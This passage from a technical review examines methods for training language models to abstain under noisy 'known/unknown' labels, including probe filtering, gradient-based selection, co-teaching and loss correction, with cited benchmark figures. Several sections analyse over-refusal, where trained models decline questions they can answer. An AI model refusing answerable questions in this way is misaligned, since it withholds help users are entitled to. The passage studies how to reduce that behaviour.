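The paper also doesn't give the number of questions used for R-Tuning or R-Tuning-01, so the comparisons with them may not be fair. The number of questions clearly matters. When GeoDe kept only the farthest 6.25% of the questions, about 4,850, $F1_{rel}$ on TriviaQA was 68.1, well below the 73.2 from 19,400 questions with the least reliable labels. The score rose to 73.4 with 12.5% of the questions and 77.6 with 25%, then fell to 75.6 with 50% and 75.4 with 75%. The paper attributes the low scores at the smallest percentages to a lack of data. The farthest questions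 may also be too extreme to teach a model where the boundary between known and unknown lies, and only a random sample of 4,850 questions could separate the two explanations.

The sweep uses the same test sets as the main results, and GeoDe uses the setting that did best on TriviaQA, so the headline score may be slightly inflated. On SciQ, keeping 12.5% did better. All these figures are averages over three random seeds, and the paper doesn't report how much the results varied between seeds.

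R-Tuning-01 is the most informative comparison because it filters without a probe. It scores 1.4 points lower than GeoDe on TriviaQA and 1.6 lower on Natural Questions. A second version of GeoDe uses the activations at the end of the model's answer instead of the end of the question. It scored 75.6 on TriviaQA, below R-Tuning-01, and tied with it on Natural Questions at 60.0. Counting ten replies therefore seems nearly as good as a probe for filtering, although it takes far more computation.

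$F1_{rel}$ can't show how many right answers GeoDe gives up, but a test with retrieved documents also reports the shares of right and wrong answers. When the documents contained the answer, Probe-Tuning gave 67.3% right and 13.0% wrong answers, while GeoDe gave 51.5% right and 9.2% wrong. By these figures, GeoDe is better only if a wrong answer is penalized more than four times as much as a right one is rewarded. With the version that uses activations after the answer, GeoDe gave more right answers than Probe-Tuning (55.8% against 54.8%) and fewer wrong ones (9.2% against 11.9%). So the filter can improve the trade-off between errors and refusals, or mostly make the model refuse more, depending on which activations the probe uses.

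### What a probe can miss

The probe learns from the same graded answers that make ordinary knowledge labels noisy. Random errors partly cancel because one boundary has to fit 10,000 questions, but systematic errors don't. If the grader rejects most right answers about manufacturers, the probe will learn that such questions are unknown, and may place them far from the boundary.

A confident mistake by the model can mislead the probe too. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The model strongly associates Obama with Chicago, and the same association gives the right answer when the model is asked where he studied. The activations may therefore look much the same in both cases.

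To identify wrong answers driven by association, Cheang and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the point where the model gives its answer. They counted a wrong answer as driven by association if this changed the output more than it did for the average right answer. Of LLaMA-3-8B's 8,787 wrong answers, 1,406 met this test. Existing detectors, including ones that use activations, separated these from right answers with an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for the other errors. (AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one.) Some resemblance between these errors and right answers is inevitable, since the test selects errors that depend on the subject as heavily as right answers do. But disturbing other parts of the computation also affected the two groups similarly.

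They then trained models to refuse one kind of error while keeping their right answers. The models learned to refuse 82% of the errors without a strong association, but only 33% of the association-driven ones. A question like the one about Obama's birthplace could therefore lie far on the "known" side and pass GeoDe's filter. Association-driven errors are most common for popular subjects, where they made up 14% of answers and right answers made up 52%.

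GeoDe was also tested only on models with up to eight billion parameters. With the smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, it scored slightly below R-Tuning on Natural Questions (53.8 against 54.1). It chooses its questions once, using the original model, and doesn't update the probe as training changes what the model can answer, so it can remove labels that were doubtful at the start but not those that become outdated during training.

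### Choosing refusals by their gradients

An older method selects training examples by their expected effect on the model. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *GRAIT*, start from the gradient, the direction in which an example changes the weights. If two examples have similar gradients, a training step on one also lowers the loss on the other. GRAIT therefore scores each "unknown" question by

$$I_{\text{ref}}(x)=\langle\nabla L(x),\,\bar g_U\rangle,$$

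where $L(x)$ is the loss on the refusal target for question $x$ and $\bar g_U$ is the average gradient over all "unknown" questions. It keeps the questions with the highest scores, since these should do most to teach refusal in general. From the "known" questions, it keeps those that the model answers correctly most often.

Each refusal that remains gets a weight proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\langle\nabla L(x),\,\bar g_U-\bar g_K\rangle}{\tau}\right).$$

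Here $\bar g_K$ is the average gradient that "known" questions would have if their targets were refusals, and $\tau$ controls how much the weights differ. The weights reduce the influence of refusals that would also teach the model to refuse questions it can answer.

Unlike the tests of GeoDe, this comparison does match the training sets. R-Tuning, CRaFT and GRAIT all used 5,000 examples for the multiple-choice tests and 10,000 for the open questions, with four refusals for each answer. The last column below gives the penalty $c$ above which GRAIT does better than CRaFT:

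| Model and test | CRaFT: right / wrong | GRAIT: right / wrong | GRAIT better if $c$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, MMLU | 43.9 / 36.4 | 43.5 / 27.1 | 0.04 |
| LLaMA2-7B, ARC-Challenge | 54.7 / 35.9 | 55.2 / 26.5 | always better |
| LLaMA2-7B, TriviaQA | 47.8 / 28.1 | 43.6 / 18.4 | 0.43 |
| LLaMA2-7B, Natural Questions | 26.7 / 62.0 | 20.8 / 49.7 | 0.48 |
| LLaMA3-8B, MMLU | 53.3 / 9.6 | 50.4 / 6.9 | 1.07 |
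| LLaMA3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 74.1 / 12.7 | 70.2 / 8.7 | 0.98 |
| LLaMA3-8B, TriviaQA | 57.8 / 27.7 | 55.3 / 18.3 | 0.27 |
| LLaMA3-8B, Natural Questions | 27.0 / 57.6 | 21.9 / 38.8 | 0.27 |

GRAIT gives fewer wrong answers in every row and fewer right answers in all but one. At $c=1$, it is ahead in seven rows, though only barely in one of them.

The gradients may have little to do with this. Zhu and colleagues also ran GRAIT on LLaMA3-8B with randomly chosen "known" questions, leaving its choice of refusals unchanged. On MMLU, this gave 61.4% right and 20.5% wrong answers, close to R-Tuning's 63.9% and 21.6%. Choosing the "known" questions with the highest correctness instead gave 50.4% right and 6.9% wrong. Almost all the difference between GRAIT and R-Tuning on this test therefore depends on choosing "known" questions by correctness, which uses no gradients. They did not test that rule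 with randomly chosen refusals, so the gradients may still contribute in combination with it. The weights add between 0.3 and 1.7 percentage points of right answers across the eight rows.

In the same experiment, keeping only the surest "known" questions also raised the refusal rate on MMLU from 18.1% to 42.7%. One explanation is that a model trained on such questions learns to answer only when it is almost certain, as if the developer had set a higher threshold. Filtering can therefore change the model's behaviour even if every label it removes is right.

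Over-refusal may also be hard to remove however the training examples are selected, because the examples that best teach a model to refuse questions it doesn't know are largely the same ones that teach it to refuse questions it does. Across the refusal examples, the influence on unknown questions and the influence on known ones had a correlation of 0.886.

### Co-teaching

GeoDe and GRAIT choose their examples before training begins. Co-teaching, which Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, proposed for image classification, chooses them again at every step. It trains two networks, $f$ and $g$, with the same design but different random starting weights:

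1. Both networks receive the same small batch of examples and compute the loss on each.
2. Each network selects the share $R$ of the batch on which its own loss is lowest.
3. Network $f$ takes a training step on the examples that $g$ selected, and $g$ on those that $f$ selected.
4. After each pass through the data, $R$ becomes smaller, until the networks discard a fixed share.

For pass $T$, the share they keep is

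$$R(T)=1-\tau\cdot\min\!\left(\frac{T}{T_k},\,1\right),$$

where $\tau$ is the proportion of wrong labels and $T_k$ is the number of passes before the discard rate reaches its maximum. With 20% wrong labels and $T_k=10$, the networks keep 98% of each batch after the first pass and 80% from the tenth onwards.

The method relies on networks learning patterns that many examples share before they memorise individual exceptions. Early in training, a husky labelled as a wolf should have a high loss, because the network has learned what dogs look like but has not yet memorised that photograph. The two networks discard more examples as training goes on, to prevent that memorisation. Each trains on the examples the other selects, because a network that picked its own training data would keep reinforcing its own mistakes, while a second network with different mistakes may catch some of them.

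Han and colleagues tested this on images with deliberately corrupted labels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 50% noise, ordinary training reached 48.9% accuracy. MentorNet, which selects low-loss examples with only one network, reached 71.1%, and co-teaching reached 74.0%. The second network helped more when the noise had a pattern. When 45% of the labels in each class were changed to one particular other class, MentorNet reached 58.1% and co-teaching 72.6%. With 20% noise, co-teaching reached 82.3%, while a method that corrects the loss reached 84.6%.

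The developer has to supply the noise rate, and accuracy depends on the value chosen. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 45% patterned noise, discarding 45% of the examples gave 87.6% accuracy, discarding about 56% gave 97.9%, and discarding about 68% gave 69.5%. For knowledge labels, the binomial formula can help estimate how many labels are wrong because of sampling, but it doesn't account for errors caused by the grader or the prompt.

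A December 2026 search of arXiv found no test of co-teaching on abstention training. The nearest evidence comes from other tasks, and abstention differs from all of them in ways that affect whether a low loss indicates a correct label.

### Losses on refusals and answers

In abstention training, every unknown question has the same short target, while the answers to known questions all differ. Once a model has learned the phrase "I don't know", only its first token is uncertain. Suppose a known question is mislabeled "unknown", and the model gives the four-token refusal a probability of 0.2. The average loss per token is $-\ln(0.2)/4\approx0.40$. Suppose another known question is labeled correctly, and the model gives its two-token reference answer a probability of 0.4. The average loss is then $-\ln(0.4)/2\approx0.46$. A rule that keeps the examples with the lowest average loss would keep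 the mislabeled question before the correctly labeled one.

Summing the losses instead of averaging them would reverse the order here, but it would also penalise answers for being long. The mix of targets matters too. If there are four refusals for each answer, a model could learn to give "I don't know" a probability of 0.8 whatever the question. Its average loss per token would then be about 0.06 on every refusal, so the loss would not distinguish right refusals from wrong ones. At the very start of training the bias is reversed, because a model that seldom refuses has a high loss on all refusals.

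One class can also have noisier labels than another. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes this problem for a classifier that separates real changes in the night sky from false detections. Standard co-teaching ranks the whole batch together, so it may discard informative examples of real events instead of focusing on the class with unreliable labels. The noise in knowledge labels can be just as uneven. With $c=1$, the "all ten right" rule of Cheng and colleagues produces almost only false "unknown" labels, so most of the discarded examples should be refusals.

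Ranking answers and refusals separately, with a discard rate for each, would remove the crudest of these biases. A low loss on an answer would then be fairly good evidence that the "known" label is correct. Gekhman and colleagues found that a model learns facts it already knows faster than new ones, so a "known" question whose loss stays high may well be one the model can't answer. A low loss on a refusal mainly means that the question resembles others labelled "unknown". Ranking refusals by loss could therefore expose an isolated mistake, but not a whole group of similar questions that a faulty grader has mislabelled.

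A further difficulty is when to measure the losses. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels*, tracked the losses of BERT, a small language model, while it learned to classify questions with 40% label noise. Examples with correct labels had lower losses at first, but the losses on both kinds fell during training and became harder to tell apart. The researchers therefore let one of their cut-offs change during training. Abstention training often makes only a few passes over the data, which limits memorisation but also leaves little time when the losses can help separate correct labels from wrong ones.

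### Hard questions with right labels

A high loss can also mean an example is hard. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on ten datasets until the loss stopped falling, then tested them on their own training examples in multiple-choice form. They counted an example as unlearned if the model chose the right option in fewer than a fifth of repeated attempts. On average, 15.3% of the examples were unlearned.

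They trace these failures to five causes:

- The model lacks background knowledge that the example requires.
- The example contradicts something the model learned in pretraining.
- Training examples contradict one another.
- Later examples overwrite what the model learned from earlier ones.
- The pattern is rare or complex, and the model has had too little training on it.

Only contradictions between training examples directly indicate wrong labels, and even then, separating the conflicting examples into different batches worked better than deleting them all. Where background knowledge was missing, further pretraining on relevant documents raised accuracy on medical questions by 12.5%. A filter that treated every high-loss example as mislabelled would have discarded these questions.

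In abstention training, hard examples with correct labels probably include many questions near the threshold, where the model most needs to learn when to refuse. GeoDe and R-Tuning-01 discard these questions by design, but at least they do so on both sides of the threshold. A loss filter could remove far more from one side than the other.

Instead of relying on loss, one can check each label against a second source. In *RobustFT*, Luo, Luo and colleagues (2024) had a model answer each training question twice, once directly and once after step-by-step reasoning. They treated the recorded answer as reliable if both of the model's answers agreed with it. For the remaining questions, the model wrote new answers with similar reliable examples in the prompt, and they kept the half with the highest model confidence. With 30% of the training answers wrong, ordinary fine-tuning lowered Llama-3.1-8B's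 accuracy on MMLU from 65.3% to 59.5%, while RobustFT raised it to 68.2%. With 70% wrong, accuracy was 37.3% after ordinary fine-tuning and 67.6% after RobustFT.

This check is meant to find wrong reference answers, so it would need to change for knowledge labels. If the model's answer contradicts a correct reference answer, the question should stay in the training set as "unknown". A suitable second source would be another measurement of which questions the model can answer, using a different prompt or grader.

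Simply asking a model to pick out the good examples is less dependable. In Luo and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B, such a method did better than ordinary fine-tuning in nine of fifteen comparisons, with large gains on some datasets and large losses on others. Even so, they say the method did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, and conclude from this that language models can't effectively identify noise.

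### Two copies of the same model

Co-teaching also needs two networks that make different mistakes. Han and colleagues started their networks from different random weights, but two copies of Llama start from the same weights and so have the same facts and misconceptions. If one copy confidently answers that Obama was born in Chicago, the other will too, and exchanging examples won't reveal the error.

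Ning and Chen (2026), in *Mitigating Endogenous Confirmation Bias in Noisy Label Learning for Vision-Language Models*, show that a pretrained model's own errors can badly distort selection. They used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to find correctly labelled pictures in datasets where 40% of the labels were wrong. Selecting by CLIP's original predictions found none of the correctly labelled pictures of Bombay cats, a breed that CLIP recognises poorly. A method that used those predictions for further training found 8%. Their method, which also compares each picture with the average features of pictures already judged clean, found all of them, and 98% of its selections were right.

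The closest test of co-teaching itself is by Gou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted but Not Broken*. They fine-tuned a model built on LLaMA-3.1-8B to answer questions about images, after replacing half of the training answers with wrong ones written by GPT-4o. Average scores over eleven tests were as follows:

| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| All answers correct | 61.65 |
| Half wrong, ordinary training | 49.13 |
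| Half wrong, low-loss selection with one network (MentorNet) | 46.21 |
| Half wrong, co-teaching | 47.97 |
| Half wrong, further training on answers the model judged correct | 60.17 |

Co-teaching did slightly better than selection with one network but worse than no selection. The selection itself must have been poor, rather than the data too scarce, because a model trained on only 40,000 correct answers, out of the usual 100,000, scored 59.3. In a separate check on models that had already trained on the corrupted answers, Gou and colleagues picked the lowest-loss examples until they had a quarter of the correct answers. Fewer than 70% of the selected answers were correct, compared with the 50% expected from picking at random. We can't tell from the scores how often the two networks made the same mistakes, so shared errors are only one possible reason for the result.

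The most successful method in the table was to ask the fine-tuned model whether each training answer was correct, then train it further on the answers it rated most likely to be correct. More than 90% of the answers selected this way were correct at the same point. The method gave little advantage with a model of half a billion parameters. Nobody has shown that it would work for "unknown" labels, where the model would have to rate its own ability rather than a given answer.

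Yuan and colleagues avoid identical copies by pairing BERT with a BiLSTM, an older type of network that memorises wrong labels sooner than BERT does. Their method treats a label as clean if both networks are confident in it and the loss is low. This works for classifying text because the right label is the same for both networks. A knowledge label describes only one model, so if Llama and Mistral exchanged "known" questions, each would train on labels that describe the other.

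A developer could still get two views of one model by training two probes on different activations, such as those before and after the answer, and could then keep only the questions on which the probes agree. *Purging the Gray Zone* compares these two sets of activations but doesn't combine them.

Co-teaching may handle stale labels better than GeoDe and GRAIT because it uses the current weights each time it selects examples. If fine-tuning makes a model able to answer a question labelled "unknown", the right answer may become more probable and the refusal less probable. The loss on the refusal then rises, and the networks may discard the example. But if they have already trained on that refusal several times, its loss may be low even if the model can now answer the question, and the stale label will stay.

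## Correcting the training loss for known error rates

Loss correction keeps every label, whereas filtering and co-teaching try to find the wrong ones. It needs only the rate at which known questions are labeled "unknown" and the rate at which unknown questions are labeled "known". The developer builds these error rates into the loss to try to get the same model from the noisy labels as from correct ones.

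Suppose that 30% of known questions carry the label "unknown" and 5% of unknown questions carry the label "known". A transition matrix sets out these invented rates, with one row for each right label:

| Right label | Recorded as "known" | Recorded as "unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Unknown | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Take a group of questions that the model can't tell apart, 60% of them known. The share with the label "known" is $0.6 \times 0.70 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.44$. A model that fits these labels treats every question in the group as more likely unknown than known, so it refuses them all. If it would answer each known question correctly and each unknown one wrongly, then with $c=1$ it gives up $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$ points per question. Undoing the noise recovers the true share:

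$$\frac{0.44-0.05}{0.70-0.05}=0.60$$

Menon and colleagues showed that noise is harmless if both error rates are below one half and similar questions have the same error rate whether they are known or unknown. Both error rates here are below one half, but most of the errors are in the same direction.

Even label errors that are equally likely in both directions can make a system more cautious. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), a classifier trained on clean labels was overconfident by 6.6 percentage points. With 20% of the labels flipped at random, its average confidence was 12.3 points below its accuracy. Part of that shift may come from the final confidence adjustment, which also used noisy labels. *IntroConformal* (2026) uses labelled examples to set a cut-off for which claims a model may make about an image. Flipping 15% of those labels at random raised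 abstention from 25.0% to 77.1%, although the error rate was already within the target before the flips.

### Backward correction

Let $q$ be the model's estimate of the probability that a question is known. The ordinary loss is $L_K=-\log q$ for a "known" label and $L_U=-\log(1-q)$ for an "unknown" one. Backward correction replaces them with two new losses, $L'_K$ and $L'_U$, chosen so that their average over the labelling errors equals the loss on the right label. That gives one equation for each row of the matrix:

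$$0.70\,L'_K+0.30\,L'_U=L_K$$
$$0.05\,L'_K+0.95\,L'_U=L_U$$

The solution is

$$L'_K=\frac{0.95\,L_K-0.30\,L_U}{0.65}\approx1.46\,L_K-0.46\,L_U$$
$$L'_U=\frac{0.70\,L_U-0.05\,L_K}{0.65}\approx1.08\,L_U-0.08\,L_K.$$

According to *Peer Loss Functions* (2019), Natarajan and colleagues derived the two-class formula in 2013. In *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016), Patrini, Rozza and colleagues extended it to any number of classes by multiplying the losses by the inverse of the transition matrix.

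The correction has the same effect as changing the targets. The model trains towards 1.46 for "known" and −0.08 for "unknown" instead of 1 and 0, and the new targets average 0.60 over the group. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, write this corrected label as $(A-a)/(b-a)$, where $A$ is the recorded label (1 or 0), $a$ is the chance that an unknown question is recorded as "known", and $b$ is the chance that a known question is recorded as "known". They used it to adjust the confidence of existing classifiers. On an income dataset with simulated label errors, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 6.6 points before adjustment, 9.2 after adjustment to the noisy labels, and 0.8 after adjustment to the corrected ones. With corrected labels, two of their three adjustment methods reduced the gap on all four datasets, and the third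 increased it on one.

Targets outside the range from 0 to 1 can make the loss fall without limit. If a model can memorise each question, it can push $q$ towards 0 on one labelled "unknown", which drives the term $-0.08\,L_K$ towards minus infinity. Hanada and Futami avoid this by keeping predictions away from 0 and 1. Dividing by $b-a$ also magnifies chance variation. In the example, estimating the group's share of known questions takes about 2.4 times as many noisy labels as correct ones for the same precision. With error rates of 40% in both directions, it would take about 26 times as many.

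### Forward correction

Forward correction leaves the labels alone and adds the noise to the model's predictions. If the model thinks a question is known with probability $q$, the chance that its recorded label is "known" should be

$$q'=0.70\,q+0.05\,(1-q)=0.05+0.65\,q.$$

The loss is then $-\log q'$ for a "known" label and $-\log(1-q')$ for an "unknown" one. For the group's labels, it is lowest at $q'=0.44$, which corresponds to $q=0.60$. This loss can't fall below zero, and it limits the influence of a label that disagrees with the model's prediction. Even at $q=1$, an "unknown" label adds at most $-\ln 0.30\approx1.2$ to the loss, because 30% of known questions get that label.

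With only two classes, a developer may not need to change the loss. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021) points out that noise of this kind preserves the best ranking of examples, so only the cut-off has to move. Here a cut-off of 0.5 on the true scale becomes $0.05+0.65\times0.5=0.375$ on the noisy one, and 0.44 is above it. This is easy to do with a classifier that has a numerical output. A model trained to write refusals has no built-in cut-off, although a developer could apply one to the model's probability of refusing.

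### What the guarantees require

Both corrections assume class-conditional noise, with a single error rate for each class. The developer must know these rates. The two rows of the matrix must also differ, or the labels would contain no information. Under these conditions, the backward loss equals the clean loss on average for any model. Forward correction guarantees only that the best possible model is the same as with clean labels, so it also requires a sufficiently flexible model and enough data.

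Patrini and colleagues tested both on film reviews that a network had to classify as positive or negative. They flipped 5% of the labels in one class and 40% in the other, which is close to the example above. The table shows accuracy in percent for two kinds of network:

| Training | Word embeddings | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| No added noise, ordinary loss | 86.7 | 87.8 |
| Noisy labels, ordinary loss | 58.1 | 71.4 |
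| Backward, true rates | 82.1 | 83.6 |
| Forward, true rates | 80.9 | 84.7 |
| Backward, estimated rates | 77.0 | 82.3 |
| Forward, estimated rates | 73.0 | 84.2 |

Correction recovered most of the lost performance. When 10% of the labels in the second class were flipped instead of 40%, ordinary training still reached 85.0% with word embeddings, and correction added less than a percentage point.

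Real errors were harder to correct. On a million clothing photographs with noisy labels, forward correction raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.8%. Training on 50,000 photographs with clean labels gave 75.2%, and fine-tuning the corrected model on those photographs gave 80.4%. A developer with a limited budget may therefore gain more from a small set of carefully measured labels than from correcting a large noisy set.

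Patrini and colleagues estimate the error rates from the noisy data alone. They first train a network with the ordinary loss. For a question that is certainly known, this network should predict the label "known" with probability 0.70, so its highest prediction over many questions estimates that entry of the matrix, and its lowest estimates the 0.05 entry. This method would give misleading estimates for knowledge labels, because the language model answers the most certainly known questions correctly every time, and sampling error never mislabels those. The estimate would capture some grading errors but miss the many sampling errors near the threshold.

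### When the label is a sentence

In abstention training, the recorded label is a whole reply. Write $\pi(y)$ for the probability that the model gives the reference answer to a question, and $\pi(r)$ for the probability that it gives the refusal. If these are the only two possible right targets, forward correction carries over directly. The losses for the two recorded targets are

$$\text{refusal: } -\log\big(0.95\,\pi(r)+0.30\,\pi(y)\big)$$
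$$\text{answer: } -\log\big(0.70\,\pi(y)+0.05\,\pi(r)\big).$$

Each is the logarithm of a weighted mixture of two likelihoods. The developer still has the reference answers to the questions labelled "unknown", because grading required them. For the example group, the total loss is lowest at $\pi(y)=0.60$ and $\pi(r)=0.40$, so a model that gives its most probable reply would answer rather than abstain.

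This method has been derived but not tested. A literature search in December 2026 found no experiment that applied any form of loss correction to abstention. The closest match, Zhu and colleagues' GRAIT, does not use a transition matrix. *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models* (2025) applies forward correction to language models, but one token at a time, on the assumption that noise changes a single token and leaves earlier tokens unchanged. That assumption does not hold here, because a wrong knowledge label replaces the entire reply.

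A single training step shows how the mixture would work. On a refusal target, the step combines an ordinary step towards the refusal with an ordinary step towards the answer, and the weight on the answer is

$$w=\frac{0.30\,\pi(y)}{0.95\,\pi(r)+0.30\,\pi(y)}.$$

Here $w$ is the probability that the "unknown" label is wrong, judged by the model's current predictions. Suppose the question about Lee DuBridge has the label "unknown", and the model gives the reference answer a probability of 0.4 and the refusal 0.2. Then $w=0.12/0.31\approx0.39$, so the step trains the model on both replies. If the model gave the answer a probability of 0.001, $w$ would be about 0.002, and the step would train the model almost entirely on the refusal.

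The correction can fail at the start of training, though. A model that has not yet learned to refuse might give the refusal sentence a probability of one in a million. Then $w$ is above 0.99 even for an answer with a probability of 0.001. The model would learn the answers to questions labelled "unknown" and might never learn to refuse. A developer would therefore have to begin with ordinary refusal training and add the correction later.

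The mixture also depends on wording. If the reference answer is "physics" but the model is more likely to write "He was a physicist", $\pi(y)$ is low even though the model can answer correctly. It is probably simpler to train the model to begin each reply with a single token that means "answer" or "refuse", and to correct only the loss on that token. This brings back the two-class problem, where the formulas apply without these complications.

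Backward correction is less suited to text. When the target is a refusal, it would subtract 0.08 times the loss on the reference answer, so training would also push that answer's probability down. The log-probability of a sentence can fall without limit, so this small term could eventually dominate the loss.

### Measuring the rates by asking again

Volunteers who mistake huskies for wolves will probably do so again, so measuring their error rate takes an expert. A knowledge label describes a model, and a developer can simply question a later checkpoint. The procedure could be as follows:

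1. Train a first model on the recorded labels. A rehearsal run like CRaFT's could serve instead.
2. Draw 1,000 training questions at random and ask this model each one a hundred times, with the prompt that users will get plus an instruction not to refuse.
3. Compare the resulting labels with the recorded ones.
4. Train again from the original model, using the corrected loss.

Suppose 600 of the questions turn out to be known, of which 180 are labeled "unknown", and 400 turn out to be unknown, of which 20 are labeled "known". The error rates are then 30% and 5%, with standard errors of about two percentage points and one percentage point. The 100,000 replies are about an eighth as many as Cheng and colleagues collected for their labels.

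Error rates measured this way reflect the combined effect of sampling error and staleness. They don't account for answers that refusal training has suppressed. They also omit any mistake the grader makes both times, unless the developer uses a better grader for the second measurement. Training with the corrected loss also produces a new model, whose error rates may differ.

### Rates that differ between questions

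An average error rate can be wrong for every kind of question. Suppose the 30% is an average over equal numbers of known questions about scientists, none of which the grader mislabels, and known questions about manufacturers, 60% of which it mislabels. In a group of scientist questions of which 45% are known, about 48% will have the label "known". Ordinary training would lead the model to refuse these, which is right with $c=1$. Correction raises the 48% to 66%, so the model wrongly answers. In a group of manufacturer questions of which 60% are known, only 26% have the label "known". Correction raises this to 32%, so the model still refuses when it should answer. Separate rates for the two subjects would fix both errors, but measuring them takes more questions.

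The error rates also change during training. Suppose that fine-tuning raises the share of known questions in the original example from 60% to 75%. The labels don't change, and 44% are still "known", so correction with the old rates still gives 60%. If the newly known questions have the same mix of labels as those that are still unknown, 57% of known questions now have the right label, down from 70%. Using the new rate in the formula gives $(0.44-0.05)/(0.57-0.05)=0.75$. Loss correction can therefore handle stale labels only if the developer keeps measuring the error rates.

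The closest tests on language models come from reinforcement learning, where a checking program rewards correct answers and sometimes makes mistakes. If it accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of right ones, the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers is multiplied by $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$. In the worked example, this factor is 0.65. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) estimated such rates for existing reward models and corrected for them. Accuracy rose by up to 6.7 percentage points on mathematics and 1.5 on programming.

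*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of checker errors. In one, forward correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the checker rejected right answers because of their format, but it added only 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers. Another found that a checker's errors depended heavily on the question and on the model that wrote the answer. The checker rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. The share of wrong answers it caught fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing them became stronger.

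In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) replaced half the reference answers to mathematics problems with wrong answers that the model had produced. Forward correction did about as well as no correction, even with the true error rates. All the methods they tried remained 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on clean data. Forward correction assumes that each reply has an independent chance of a wrong verdict, but a wrong reference answer leads to the same wrong verdict every time. Knowledge labels also contain such errors when the reference answer is wrong or the grader always rejects the model's usual wording.

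Fine-tuning on labelled examples raises similar doubts. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes loss correction as effective for image classification. It also cites earlier work in which BERT withstood artificial label noise but did much worse with realistic noise that varied between examples.

### Training on the fraction correct

Sampling error needs no correction if the developer never rounds the measured fraction to a label. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) adds an output to a language model that estimates the chance of answering a question correctly. For training, the model answers each question 30 times. If 20 replies are right, the training set gets 20 copies of the question marked "I know" and 10 marked "I don't know". This is equivalent to training on a fractional target of $f=20/30$ with the loss

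$$-f\log q-(1-f)\log(1-q).$$

Because this formula is linear in the target $f$, and $f$ averages to the success probability $p$ over repeated sampling, the average loss is $-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)$, which is smallest at $q=p$. Statisticians call a loss with this property a proper scoring rule. Chance errors in the fractions therefore cancel out over many similar questions, even with one reply per question. If the total number of replies is fixed, it is better to spread them over more questions than to sample more replies per question.

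Rounding the fractions to binary labels removes this property. For questions with a success probability of 0.9, the fractions average 0.9, but the "all ten right" rule of Cheng and colleagues labels only 35% of the questions "known". A model trained on those labels learns to predict 0.35. The rule turns harmless sampling error into class noise that a larger training set won't remove.

The study's largest model, with 52 billion parameters, gave well-calibrated estimates on new TriviaQA questions and had an AUROC of 0.864 there. On a test of predicting a passage's last word, its AUROC was only 0.606 after training on trivia alone, but 0.853 after training on four kinds of task. Because the output is a probability, a developer can compare it with $c/(1+c)$ and change $c$ later without retraining.

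A similar calculation works for models that write refusals. If the loss weights the answer by $f$ and the refusal by $c(1-f)$, the answer becomes the more probable reply exactly when the average success probability in a group exceeds $c/(1+c)$. This is again only a derivation. The answers should be the model's own correct replies, since reference answers would teach it facts it doesn't know.

Fractional targets don't fix staleness or grading errors, because they still average to the success probability that the developer measured before fine-tuning.

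Outdated fractions may still be useful for ranking questions. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* took two models with different pretraining data, A and B, and trained each to predict both its own correctness and the other's. When predicting B's correctness, the model trained from B had an AUROC of 0.872, and the one trained from A had 0.846. When predicting A's correctness, both had 0.863. So much of what they learned must have been how hard a question is for models in general. Two checkpoints of one model should differ less than A and B, so old fractions would probably rank most questions well. They could still put many questions on the wrong side of a threshold.

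### Losses that need no error rates

Robust losses limit the influence of labels that the model finds improbable, so the developer doesn't have to measure any rates. Zhang and Sabuncu's generalized cross-entropy (2018) replaces $-\log p$ with

$$\frac{1-p^{\gamma}}{\gamma},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives the recorded label and $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. As $\gamma$ approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary loss. Otherwise, each training step is $p^\gamma$ times its ordinary size, so surprising labels count for less.

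In the worked example, this would make over-refusal worse. With $\gamma=0.7$, the loss on the group is lowest when the model predicts "known" with probability 0.31, which is further from the true 0.60 than the 0.44 that ordinary training gives. The loss pushes predictions towards the majority label, and here labelling errors have made that label "unknown" when it should be "known". It would also slow the learning of refusals at the start, when the model assigns every refusal a low probability.

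*Label Noise* (2023) places robust and corrected losses in a single family and finds that models can overfit with either, including with forward correction. Noisy labels are partly unpredictable, so a model can't reduce the loss on them to zero without memorising individual labels. For a group of questions with 44% "known" labels, the lowest loss possible without memorising is about 0.69 per question. The paper's method puts a lower bound on the training loss to prevent memorisation.

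### Moving probability to a rejection token

Two methods dispense with recorded knowledge labels and derive the target from the model's current predictions. Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, add a special IDK token to the model's vocabulary and continue pretraining on ordinary text. When the model's most probable next token is the right one, the target stays the same. Otherwise, part of the target moves to the IDK token. The share that moves is

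$$\lambda=\frac12\left(1-\frac{p_{\text{right}}}{p_{\max}}\right),$$

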